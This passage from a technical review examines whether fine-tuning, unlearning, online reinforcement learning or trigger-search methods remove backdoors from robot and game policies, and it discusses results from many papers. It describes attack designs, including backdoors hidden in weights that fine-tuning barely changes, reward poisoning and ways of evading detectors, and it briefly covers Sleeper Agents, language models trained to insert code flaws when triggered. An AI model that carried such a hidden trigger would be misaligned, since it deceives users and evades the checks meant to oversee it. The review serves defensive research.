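*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, published in November 2026, tested clean fine-tuning on one model and one group of tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The trigger was an object in the scene, which the backdoor made the robot pick up and put on a plate, whatever the instruction said. After each amount of clean training, the researchers ran 500 episodes with the trigger and 500 without it.

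| Clean training steps | Instructed task completed, no trigger | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |

The first 1,000 steps weakened the backdoor noticeably. The next 4,000 lowered both success rates by about the same amount, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The later drop may therefore be a general loss of skill, which the researchers also think probably explains part of the decline. With 500 episodes per condition, the difference between 77.4% and 73.4% could also be chance.

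These figures may also make the repair look better than it was. An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's whole task, so a robot that picks up the wrong object and drops it counts as a failed attack. Before fine-tuning, the robot finished the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered episodes but failed to do what it was told in 96.2%. A user would mainly want to know how much fine-tuning reduced that 96.2% failure rate.

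*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a ready-made robot model and has no influence on what users do with it afterwards. The attack, INFUSE, places the backdoor in parts of the network that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. In one model, fine-tuning changed these parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that changed most.

The researchers planted backdoors while training on one collection of LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned on clean demonstrations of other tasks. Unlike the success rate in the November study, their attack score multiplies the share of task success that the trigger destroys by the share of normal success that the backdoored model keeps. The task success in the table is an average over four groups of tasks.

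| Model after clean fine-tuning | Task success with the trigger present | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.4% | – |
| Simple data poisoning | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| BadVLA, an earlier attack | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| Backdoor in the parts that change most | 82.9% | 10.8% |
| Backdoor spread over the whole network | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Backdoor in the parts that barely change (INFUSE) | 3.1% | 95.3% |

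The last three rows are the most useful to compare, because they differ mainly in where the backdoor is. After the same kind of clean fine-tuning, their scores ranged from 10.8% to 95.3%. On a real robot arm, INFUSE scored 79.8% and BadVLA 36.6%. That test is less precise, because even the clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks.

The row for simple data poisoning is the closest match to an attacker who only supplies records and can't choose which weights will hold the backdoor. Fine-tuning removed most of this backdoor, which is encouraging, but the backdoor may have been weak to begin with. *BadVLA* (2025) tried a similar kind of data poisoning, which failed completely and left a model that couldn't do its normal tasks either.

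The two papers disagree about how well the BadVLA backdoor survives fine-tuning. BadVLA reports average attack scores between 90.6% and 97.9% after fine-tuning on other tasks, depending on where the researchers planted the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7%. They object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. The BadVLA method keeps part of the network fixed while the rest learns from clean data. The most likely explanation for the different results seems to be that BadVLA's later fine-tuning also left that part fixed, which would have largely protected the backdoor, whereas training the whole network would overwrite more of it. Neither paper tests this directly.

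### When does clean fine-tuning work?

The simple policy from the start of this section helps to explain why the results differ so much. Treat the observation as one list of numbers x, and let δ be the change that the trigger makes to it. One training step on a clean record then changes the torque that the trigger adds by

change = −η · (a − a*) · (x·δ)

The change is large only if the learning rate η is high enough, the policy's error on the clean record (a − a*) is substantial, and the record overlaps with the trigger (measured by x·δ). Deep networks are more complicated, but the same factors should matter there.

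A policy with a successful backdoor already acts well on clean data, so the error stays small. In the BAFFLE test, the clean records came from the same task and source as the original training data, so the policies had little left to learn and their weights probably moved little. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model had to learn new tasks, which requires larger changes. This may be why ordinary fine-tuning weakened several of their backdoors much more than it weakened BAFFLE's. But larger changes help only if they affect the weights that hold the backdoor, and INFUSE avoided those changes.

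Developers often freeze part of a downloaded model to save memory and computing time. This preserves any backdoor stored entirely in the frozen part, provided that the rest of the network still passes its signal on. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore has reason to train the whole network, but this may not remove the backdoor, because ordinary training barely changes some parts. When Zhou and colleagues reset a fifth of the network's parts, INFUSE's score fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. They suggest that developers look for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning.

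A higher learning rate moves all the weights further, but it can also destroy useful skills. In the November study, normal task success had already fallen by five percentage points after 5,000 steps. With a high enough rate, the developer would erase everything the policy had learned and would in effect be training a new one on the clean data.

The best evidence that overlap matters comes from UBA-ORL, the deletion attack of Wang and colleagues. Its masking records pair the trigger with good actions, a combination that ordinary clean data lack. In the Hopper experiment with TD3+BC, 2.5% of the data paired the trigger with bad actions and 7.5% paired it with good ones. Ten triggered steps then lowered the return from 3,646 to 3,473. After Wang and colleagues retrained without the masking records, the same trigger lowered the return from 3,637 to 2,703.

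In a control experiment, the same number of ordinary clean trajectories were deleted instead. The trigger then reduced return by 244 points, compared with 934 after the masking records were deleted. So records that showed the right action with the trigger present suppressed the backdoor, and the amount of clean data mattered much less. But masking didn't always work: with IQL on Hopper, the trigger still reduced return by 26% with the masking records in place.

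A defender could use the same effect by training the policy on triggered observations paired with correct actions, but would first have to recover the trigger. Fine-tuning by interaction with the environment also differs, because the policy collects new data and receives rewards for its own actions.

The developer also needs the trigger to test whether a repair has worked. Without it, they can see only that the fine-tuned policy still performs well in ordinary conditions, as the backdoored policy did.

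### Other offline policies and machine unlearning

These tests don't cover every kind of offline policy. For example, the nine algorithms in the BAFFLE test did not include decision transformers, which predict the next action from the recent trajectory and the return the user wants. Wang and colleagues do list an attack on them, called TrojanTO. Decision transformers learn by predicting recorded actions, much as in behavioural cloning, so further training on clean data would probably leave a backdoor in place for the same reasons.

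Machine unlearning is more direct than fine-tuning. Its goal is to turn a trained policy into the one the developer would have had without certain records. Deleting the records and retraining from scratch does this exactly. Approximate methods adjust the existing policy instead, which is much faster. Gong and colleagues suggested unlearning as a defence against BAFFLE but didn't test it.

*TrajDeleter* (2024) describes an approximate deletion method for offline reinforcement learning. The method trains the policy to forget the chosen trajectories while retaining the others, then trains it a little longer to stabilize it. Wang and colleagues used this method in three of their attack experiments. It needed about 18,000 updates, compared with 500,000 for retraining.

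| Task and algorithm | Loss from the trigger before unlearning | Loss after TrajDeleter | Increase with TrajDeleter | Increase with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 10.8% | 25.1% | 14.4 points | 20.9 points |
| Hopper, BCQ | 12.8% | 33.4% | 20.7 points | 26.0 points |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −9.3% | 26.4% | 35.7 points | 39.2 points |

The losses rose because the deleted trajectories were the masking ones. Still, TrajDeleter achieved 69% to 91% of the effect of full retraining with less than 4% of the updates, so it evidently can remove much of what a policy learned from particular trajectories. If the developer gave it the poisoned trajectories instead, it might remove much of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and a partly removed backdoor could still be harmful.

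Unlearning also requires the developer to know which trajectories to delete, and filters often fail to find them. It is therefore most useful when the developer can trace the poisoned data to one contributor's uploads. It suits attacks in which the attacker submits whole trajectories, as in UBA-ORL. With BAFFLE, deleting every affected trajectory would leave almost no data.

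## Does online reinforcement learning remove the backdoor?

Unlike fine-tuning on recorded data, online reinforcement learning can test the harmful action, because the policy acts in the environment and receives rewards for its own actions. In offline-to-online fine-tuning, developers train a policy, usually with a value network, on a fixed dataset, then let the policy act and continue training on the results. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained only offline are often mediocre and fail in states that the dataset doesn't cover.

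Apparently nobody has published a test of whether online reinforcement learning removes a backdoor that came from a poisoned offline dataset. The closest experiments suggest that ordinary online training leaves most of a backdoor in place, mainly because the trigger rarely or never appears during that training.

### When the trigger appears during training

A poisoned value network overrates the harmful action in triggered states. If an online robot meets the trigger, takes that action and falls, the low return contradicts the estimate. In the simplest form of value learning, each such experience moves the estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards the observed return G:

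new Q = old Q + α · (G − old Q)

Suppose the value network estimates a value of 300 for the harmful action and 250 for the correct one, but the robot falls after taking the harmful action and collects only 100. With α = 0.1, three such falls lower the estimate from 300 to 280, then 262, then 246. The correct action now has the higher value, and the policy learns to choose it. A neural network usually needs far more updates, but they move the estimate in the same direction.

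All this requires the trigger to appear during online training. If it occurs naturally once in ten million steps, as in the earlier example, a million steps of training have about a 10% chance of including it.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because online algorithms vary the policy's actions rather than its observations. A robot trying unusual torques might reach joint velocities that match a trigger made of its own sensor readings, but no torque will put a white patch on its camera image. Visiting states that resemble the trigger may not help much either, because if the backdoor is well hidden, the policy acts correctly in those states and training has no mistake to penalize.

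If the trigger never appears during online training, no reward discourages the harmful action, and a weight that responds only to the trigger gets no gradient, just as in training on clean records. Online training may still change the other weights considerably, because the policy keeps reaching new situations, and this could weaken the backdoor by accident. The outcome probably depends largely on what the developer does with the old dataset.

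### How stored data go on teaching the backdoor

Many online algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Li and colleagues describe two common ways of including the offline dataset. A developer can load the whole dataset into the buffer and add new steps to it, so that the old data gradually make up a smaller share. Or the developer can keep the offline data and the new steps in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch, often half, from each.

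Suppose 10% of the offline records are poisoned and each batch has 256 records. If half of each batch comes from the offline data, about 13 of those 128 records are poisoned. The table compares the possible arrangements for a dataset of one million records, assuming the shared buffer never deletes anything.

| Online steps so far | Poisoned records per batch, one shared buffer | Half of each batch from old data | Old data discarded |
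|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 4 million | 5.1 | 12.8 | 0 |

With the half-and-half arrangement, 100,000 updates draw poisoned records about 1.3 million times. Each draw again pairs the harmful action with a high reward when the trigger is present, so the developer is still training on poisoned data even if the environment is clean.

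Stored poison also makes the backdoor harder to unlearn when the trigger does appear. The value network then trains on two kinds of record for the harmful action, poisoned ones that imply a high value and real ones that imply a low value. If a share ρ of these records is poisoned, the estimate settles near the weighted average:

Q ≈ ρ · Q_poison + (1 − ρ) · Q_real

With the values from the example above, the poisoned records give the harmful action a value of 300, and the real ones give it 100. The estimate drops below the correct action's 250 only if ρ is less than 75%. Each batch holds 12.8 poisoned records, so it must also contain more than 4.3 real records of the harmful action with the trigger present. These have to come from the batch's 128 online records, so the robot would have to make the triggered mistake in about one online step in thirty. A rare trigger would not appear that often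 by chance.

Even then, the correction might not last. Once the policy stops taking the harmful action, it collects no new data showing that the action is harmful, and the old data makes up a shrinking share of the online buffer. The poisoned records still make up a fixed share of each batch, so the estimate for the harmful action could rise again.

The masking records in *UBA-ORL*, which pair the trigger with good actions, offer some indirect support for this picture. In the three configurations where Wang and colleagues report the amounts alongside approximate unlearning results, they used two to three times as many masking records as harmful ones. Deleting the masking records restored the backdoor. These experiments involved no online training, but a developer who deleted the online experience containing the trigger and kept the old dataset might restore the backdoor in the same way.

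Resetting the network doesn't help if the poisoned data stay. RLPD, an established method, starts online training from random weights and fills half of each batch with offline data. The new network would start without a backdoor but would probably learn one from the poisoned offline data. The same problem can arise after behavioural cloning, which doesn't train a value network. Li and colleagues fitted one to the offline dataset after cloning. If the dataset were poisoned, this step would introduce the false rewards that cloning had ignored.

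### Training without the old dataset

Discarding the offline data stops the policy from being trained repeatedly on poisoned examples, but it can also damage the policy. Li and colleagues compared methods that relied on the trained policy and discarded the old data with methods that kept using the data, to find when each works better. They did not test backdoors. They combined 21 datasets from simulated robot and navigation tasks with three offline training methods, for a total of 63 settings, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

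| Before online training | Settings | Discarding the data worked better | No clear difference | Keeping the data worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than the dataset's average return | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy worse than the dataset's average return | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

When a policy already outperforms its dataset, discarding suspect data usually improves performance and also stops the policy from learning from any poisoned examples. When the policy performs worse than the dataset, the developer has to choose between performance and safety. Poisoning may also distort this comparison, because inflated rewards raise the dataset's apparent average return.

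Li and colleagues also measured how value networks changed after the old data were removed. In one example where the policy was worse than the dataset, the network's error on the old records rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its value estimates diverged. In another where the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates stayed stable. Such large changes might also disrupt the false values attached to a trigger. But a network whose estimates become inaccurate hasn't necessarily learned that the triggered action is harmful, and Li and colleagues didn't measure any triggered states.

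*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more complete loss of the original behaviour. The policies in the study have two parts. A behaviour model, trained by cloning on the offline dataset, proposes plausible actions, and a value network helps to choose among them or to train a faster policy. The researchers trained these policies offline for one million updates, discarded the dataset, and continued training online for one million steps on 35 simulated tasks.

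When the behaviour model kept cloning during online training, it could copy only the policy's own recent actions. Its error on held-out offline actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 online steps. The policy's actions became less varied, so it explored less and gave the value network less to learn from. The success rate ended at zero in all six configurations of one follow-up test. Freezing the behaviour model while the value network kept learning preserved the original behaviour and usually led to much better performance.

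Continued cloning might also erase a backdoor, since it changed the network a great deal. But Islam and colleagues measured forgetting on ordinary recorded states, not on triggered ones, and the policy lost its useful skills as well. The layer next to the output drifted within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, while deeper layers took longer, so a part of the network that recognises the trigger could outlast the part that produces the original actions.

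Freezing the behaviour model gave the best performance, but it would probably preserve a backdoor because the model would still propose mostly harmful actions when the trigger appeared. In versions where the value network only selects among the proposals, even an accurate one couldn't choose a good action that the model never proposed.

### The closest experiments

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared *BIRD*, a method for finding and removing backdoors, with plain fine-tuning, in which they continued training backdoored policies in an environment without the trigger. They tested five backdoored policies in each of nine scenarios and averaged the results over 1,000 games per policy.

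| Scenario | First training of the policy | Score without the trigger, before fine-tuning | Score with the trigger, before | Score with the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Online | 298 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Space Invaders | Online | 610 | 19 | 21 |
| Qbert | Online | 13,488 | 150 | 173 |
| Seaquest | Online | 1,719 | 146 | 159 |
| StarCraft team, QMIX algorithm | Online | 74.4% wins | 6.5% | 6.7% |
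| StarCraft team, COMA algorithm | Online | 93.0% wins | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Behavioural cloning | 52.8% wins | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Sumo | Behavioural cloning | 28.9% wins | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged players) | Behavioural cloning | 49.7% wins | 22.5% | 21.5% |

Fine-tuning recovered less than 1% of the lost score in each of the four Atari games. The Breakout policies still scored about 11 with the trigger, although their score without it rose from 298 to 317. In the two-player games, the changes ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 1.9, and all were smaller than the spread among the backdoored policies before fine-tuning.

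The last three rows come closest to a direct test, because their policies learned from recorded games and then trained further in the environment. They use the *BACKDOORL* attack, in which the attacker controls all the recordings and the training, and the policy learns without rewards. So these results provide little evidence about how online training affects a value network that has learned false rewards from a partly poisoned dataset.

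Learning in the environment isn't always better than learning from clean records. In the same three games, Wang, Javed and colleagues had raised the win rate in triggered games by 7 to 15 percentage points by retraining on recorded normal games, clearly more than plain fine-tuning achieved in *BIRD*. The difference may be due to the amount of training, or to the many examples of winning play in the recorded games. A policy that already plays about as well as its opponent may learn little from clean matches.

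In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested longer online fine-tuning, but on a policy that had learned online from the start. The attacker supplied an opponent for the policy to train against, which occasionally did nothing for four steps as the trigger. If the policy then also did nothing for four steps, the opponent began to lose on purpose, so the policy received genuine rewards for the harmful response without anyone altering a dataset.

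The researchers then continued training against normal opponents in Surround, a two-player Atari game. The last column of the table gives the return when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger.

| Additional training steps | Triggers that worked | Return without the trigger | Return with frequent triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
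| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more here than in *BIRD*'s Atari games, but it still closed only about a quarter of the gap between the normal and the triggered return. The backdoor may have weakened more because its trigger, an opponent doing nothing for four steps, can occur in ordinary play. The policy could have met it occasionally during fine-tuning, this time without a reward for the harmful response. Liu and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reducing how often the trigger appears in training, and they had found that their attack still works when the trigger is rare.

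The share of triggers that worked barely changed after 102,400 steps, but the return under frequent triggers was still rising, so it is hard to tell whether the backdoor would have disappeared with more training. The experiment was also short compared with the million online steps that Islam and colleagues used.

In an earlier study of language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. Price, Panickssery and colleagues later found in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) that persistence depends on the trigger. Ordinary supervised safety training was more effective at removing backdoors triggered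 by news headlines from after the end of a model's training data than backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

### Poisoning that takes effect during fine-tuning

Online training can also bring out harm that did not show before. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang designed a poisoning attack that leaves the offline-trained policy working normally but lowers its return once online training begins. The attack needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but a test before fine-tuning would miss it much as it would miss a backdoor.

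The attack changes only rewards, to try to raise the value network's estimates for all actions by a similar amount. Suppose a good action is worth 8, and a bad action that never occurs in the dataset is worth 2. A conservative algorithm might estimate them at 8 and 1. If poisoning adds 8 to both, the estimates become 16 and 9, and the policy still chooses the good action. Online, the policy takes the good action repeatedly, and that action's estimate falls back to its true value of 8. The bad action is still estimated at 9, so the policy now tries it.

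Yu and colleagues used CQL for offline training and soft actor-critic for the online stage. They altered the rewards of 2% of the records in three robot tasks, and in each task the offline-trained policies scored about as well as unpoisoned ones. During online training, the poisoned policies' return dropped from about 3,000 to 2,600 on Hopper and from about 3,800 to 2,500 on Walker2D. Unpoisoned Walker2D policies varied between 3,200 and 4,000. An attacker with access to the victim's networks lowered the Hopper return to about 2,000.

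The poison might be easier to find in the data than in the offline policy's performance. Hopper's rewards lie between 0 and 6, but the attack could change the rewards it altered by 4 on average and by up to 5. Increases that large would push many rewards above 6, where a simple range check could find them.

A developer who sees performance drop during online training may not suspect poisoned data. Performance often falls at the start of online training even with clean data, because the policy begins to act in situations where its value estimates are poor. Yu and colleagues expect the policy to recover eventually, since new experience corrects the inflated estimates. This is the biggest difference between their attack and a backdoor with a rare trigger. The policy can take the inflated actions in ordinary states, so it tries them and learns their true value, but it may never encounter the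 trigger.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test could start with the poisoned Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D datasets from *BAFFLE*. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned policies trained on these datasets, but only with recorded data. Researchers would train policies offline with CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, then continue training each one online for a million steps under four conditions. Given the arguments above, each condition should produce a different result.

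| During online training | Old dataset fills half of each batch | Old dataset discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger never appears | Backdoor stays, because the poisoned records keep teaching it | Backdoor weakens only by accident |
| Trigger appears with its true rewards | Backdoor weakens only if real experience outweighs the poison | Backdoor disappears |

Researchers should vary how often the trigger appears, for instance from one step in 1,000 to one in 20, to find how frequent it must be before the policy begins to unlearn the harmful action. They also need to put policies trained on clean data through the same online training, with the same trigger. Otherwise, a change in return when the trigger is present could come from a general gain or loss of skill.

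To test whether online reinforcement learning removes the backdoor, researchers would measure the return every 50,000 steps under three conditions: no trigger, isolated triggered steps, and twenty triggered steps in a row. They should also record the value network's estimates for the harmful and correct actions in triggered states. If the triggered return recovers while the harmful action still has the higher estimate, the policy may relapse later.

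Testing three algorithms on three tasks under four conditions, with ten random seeds each, takes 360 runs at a single trigger rate, or 720 with the clean policies. This is feasible, since Li and colleagues used nearly 3,800 runs to compare six methods in 63 settings with ten seeds each.

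## Can the trigger be recovered from a trained policy and unlearned?

Further training leaves most backdoors in place because the trigger hardly ever appears. A developer who knew the trigger could include it in further training and use true rewards or correct actions to teach the policy better behaviour. Several methods therefore search a trained policy for its trigger. They have to find one pattern among an enormous number of candidates and distinguish a planted trigger from an odd input that would make any neural network misbehave.

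### Why a search built for classifiers misses policy backdoors

Neural Cleanse is a widely used search method for image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. In a clean network, this patch is usually large. If a backdoor makes the network classify every marked image as a "speed limit" sign, a tiny patch is enough for that class, so Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose patch is unusually small.

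Researchers use it on a policy by treating each action as a class. Gong and colleagues ran it on their BAFFLE policies, nine for each of four tasks. It identified 2 of the 36 poisoned policies, one in Walker2D and one in the driving task, and none in Hopper or Half-Cheetah.

They attribute this to their backdoor being untargeted, meaning that the bad action differs from state to state, so no small change to the observation produces the same action everywhere. The robots' actions are also continuous torques, so there are no discrete classes to test one by one. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider Neural Cleanse inapplicable to such policies.

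Neural Cleanse did poorly even in games with a short list of actions. Yuan and colleagues used an F1 score to compare the triggers it recovered with the real ones. It scored between 0.22 and 0.30 on three Atari games and 0.045 on a StarCraft team game. Retraining on a wrong trigger can also damage the policy. In Breakout, it lowered the game score from 22.3 to 12.7 without the trigger and from 16.4 to 11.5 with the trigger present.

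### Searching with the policy's own value network

BIRD, the method that Chen and colleagues compared with plain fine-tuning, uses something that classifiers lack: a value network, which false rewards have taught to expect a high return when the trigger is present. BIRD looks for a small change Δ to the observation that raises this expectation as far as possible. In simplified form, it maximises

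average over states of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁ · size(Δ) − λ₂ · roughness(Δ)

The two penalties favour small, solid patches over scattered dots, because most known image triggers are small patches. BIRD draws random changes, scores them with the value network, and shifts later draws towards those that scored well. It doesn't follow the value network's gradients, because following them could produce patterns that score well without affecting the policy's actions.

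The next step is a test in a clean environment. BIRD adds the recovered pattern to every observation and measures the change in real return:

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return

For a clean policy, a pattern that raises the estimated value should improve the actions or leave them unchanged, so φ should be zero or positive. For a backdoored policy, the estimate rises while the real return collapses. BIRD reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, assuming that every policy tested is close to optimal.

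The evaluation of BIRD covered nine game scenarios, each with five clean and five backdoored policies. Detection had an F1 score of 1.0 for the COMA team in StarCraft and 0.909 for Qbert, where BIRD flagged all five backdoored policies and one clean one. In the two-player game You Shall Not Pass, the score was only 0.667. Flagging three backdoored policies and one clean one would give that score, but so would flagging all ten.

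When Chen and colleagues judged the same patterns by size, as Neural Cleanse does, the scores fell to 0.347, 0.571 and 0.263, even with a carefully tuned threshold. The drop in real return is clearly a better sign of a backdoor than pattern size, although each scenario had only ten policies, so a single mistake changes the score a lot.

### Resetting neurons before retraining

The recovered pattern often differs from the real trigger. Chen and colleagues found that simple retraining made a policy resist the recovered pattern but not the real one. Adding random noise to the pattern during retraining didn't solve this. However, both patterns strongly activated many of the same neurons, so BIRD removes the backdoor in four steps:

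1. Show the policy the recovered pattern and record every neuron's activation.
2. Reset the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero.
3. Retrain the whole policy in the environment with true rewards, adding the recovered pattern from time to time.
4. On clean observations, keep the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones.

The last step preserves the policy's ordinary skill by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small enough divergence guarantees a small change in clean return.

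The table shows average scores over 1,000 games per policy. In the triggered games, every observation contains the real trigger. State projection is an alternative defence that replaces each observation with a similar one that looks clean. It doesn't apply to the team games or the two-player games.

| Scenario | Before repair: clean / triggered | State projection: clean / triggered | BIRD: clean / triggered |
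|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 / 8 | 142 / 140 | 320 / 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 / 19 | 238 / 325 | 529 / 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 / 150 | 4,941 / 6,180 | 13,389 / 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 / 146 | 932 / 853 | 1,741 / 1,686 |
| StarCraft team, QMIX | 74.4% / 6.5% | – | 70.2% / 70.9% |
| StarCraft team, COMA | 93.0% / 1.3% | – | 89.2% / 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% / 16.5% | – | 48.2% / 46.7% |
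| Sumo | 28.9% / 11.2% | – | 27.2% / 25.1% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged players) | 49.7% / 22.5% | – | 44.2% / 43.1% |

BIRD closed between 76% and 98% of the gap between the triggered and the clean score. It usually lowered the clean score slightly, with the largest loss, 13%, in Space Invaders. State projection also restored much of the triggered score in the Atari games, but it cut the clean score by roughly half or more.

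These results are for removal alone, because Chen and colleagues repaired all five backdoored policies in each scenario, including any that the detection step had missed. In practice, a developer would probably not repair a policy that detection had missed.

The resets accounted for much of the improvement in triggered performance. When Chen and colleagues retrained on the same recovered patterns without resets, the triggered score in Qbert was 0 instead of 12,694. The COMA team won 6.7% of triggered games instead of 90.7%, and the You Shall Not Pass policies won 29.5% instead of 46.7%.

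Recovering the trigger more precisely should also help. In *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a study of classifiers, attack success rates after repair were 2.2% and 2.6% for the two least accurately recovered triggers and 0.22% or less for the other four.

### Attackers who know about the search

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of evading BIRD, both in Space Invaders. In the first, the trigger changed its shape and position from state to state. This was a weak test of BIRD because the attack barely worked, lowering the score only from 580 to 510. In the second, the attacker kept the policy's weights small so that no neuron would stand out. BIRD still raised the triggered score from 170 to 512, close to the repaired policy's clean score of 563.

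Later attacks evaded defenses better by hiding the false rewards that BIRD depends on. When Yu and colleagues tested backdoors planted with only limited changes to the rewards, BIRD's recovery score fell from 0.883 to 0.641, and SHINE's from 1.074 to 0.722. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports that a backdoor added after training evaded both methods on three Atari games. If the attacker edits only the policy's weights, the value network may contain no trace of the trigger. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes backdoors that need no false rewards, and says that earlier work had already shown BIRD and state projection to be "easily evaded".

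### Searching for an opponent's moves

A search can also skip the value network and look directly for whatever makes the policy fail. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. It trains a new opponent against the frozen suspect policy, rewarding that opponent for the suspect's losses. The opponent acts for 10 to 40 steps, then stands still for 50 steps while the method checks whether the suspect fails. The wait is necessary because a triggered robot takes time to fall over.

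The method needs an environment and its rewards, but not the suspect policy's weights. Guo and colleagues repeated the search from 500 random starting conditions because a trigger may work only from some positions. The search succeeded in at least 11.6% of them for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. It never found a trigger in a benign policy, so repeated searches separated all the backdoored policies from the benign ones. They tested 50 of each per game.

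At a success rate of 11.6%, a developer would need about 25 searches for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues found that three searches were enough. The low success rate may come from weaker backdoors, which make the policy move randomly or stand still instead of falling. The search was very easy in Sumo because nearly any unusual move by the opponent made the backdoored policy fail.

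To repair the policy, they replaced each bad action in recordings of the triggered failures with a better one, found by trying alternatives in the environment. They then trained the policy by behavioural cloning on these corrected recordings and on normal games. The repaired policies' win rates were at least three percentage points higher than those of policies retrained on normal games alone. An attacker can evade the search by making the policy fail slowly, but this weakened the attack considerably in all four games tested.

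*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, in which each branch is a possible sequence of opponent moves. The method plays a sequence against the suspect policy in a simulator, adds up the policy's losses, and uses the total to decide which branch to extend. Some new moves are random, and others are close to the most damaging move so far. At the end, it replays the worst sequences to confirm they work reliably.

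The table shows what share of 500 searches found a trigger, with each search limited to 1,000 episodes. In the mobile network, the policy assigns phones to base stations, and one malicious phone sends the trigger signals.

| Suspect policy | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
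| Mobile network, trigger works sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger seldom works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves on the four-legged robot, whose backdoor was easy to set off by accident. The tree search did much better in most settings, but it missed more triggers when the policy seldom responded to them. *Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that rare triggers may stay hidden.

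The tree search leaves the network unchanged. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, it simulates alternative actions and replaces the policy's action with the best one. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a benign policy, but each replacement took about 2,000 simulated steps. In Atari games, the method covers one of 49 squares of the screen at a time and checks whether that changes the policy's action. This works only on images that already contain the trigger.

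### Learning the trigger from failed episodes

SHINE also needs observations that contain the trigger. Yuan and colleagues assume that an attack has already happened and that the developer has recordings of the failures. Twenty failed episodes were enough in their tests. One model picks out the steps that best explain each failure. A second model hides as much of the observation at those steps as it can without changing the policy's action. The part it can't hide is probably the trigger.

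The recovered triggers were accurate, with F1 scores from 0.93 to nearly 1. The developer then retrains the policy in the environment where the trigger appears, while keeping its behaviour on clean observations close to the original. Yuan and colleagues prove that the retrained policy does at least as well as before in that environment, and that

|clean return before − clean return after| ≤ C · (largest KL divergence on clean states)

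where C is a constant. The first guarantee promises improvement, not the removal of the backdoor. In practice, the algorithm also limits the average divergence instead of the largest, and it decides which states are clean by using the recovered trigger. The guarantees are therefore weaker if the recovery is wrong.

In all eight tests, SHINE brought the score in the triggered environment to within four percentage points of the original clean score, or above it. In Run to Goal with four-legged players, for instance, the win rate rose from 16.2% to 52.4%. But *Plan2Cleanse* reports failing to reproduce SHINE's published performance on Atari games, even with the official code and after several emails with SHINE's first author.

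Yuan and colleagues also report a baseline relevant to online fine-tuning. They continued reinforcement learning in the environment where the trigger appeared, using true rewards and without trying to identify the trigger. This closed between 6% of the gap (in Pong) and 92% (in Space Invaders). Training with the trigger present therefore helps a policy unlearn it, but how much it helps varies greatly between games. The Pong policy also lost more than half of its clean score.

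### Do these searches work on offline-trained policies?

No one seems to have published a test of any of these four methods on a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning. State projection, the only defence designed for reinforcement learning that Gong and colleagues tried on BAFFLE, weakened the backdoor without removing it.

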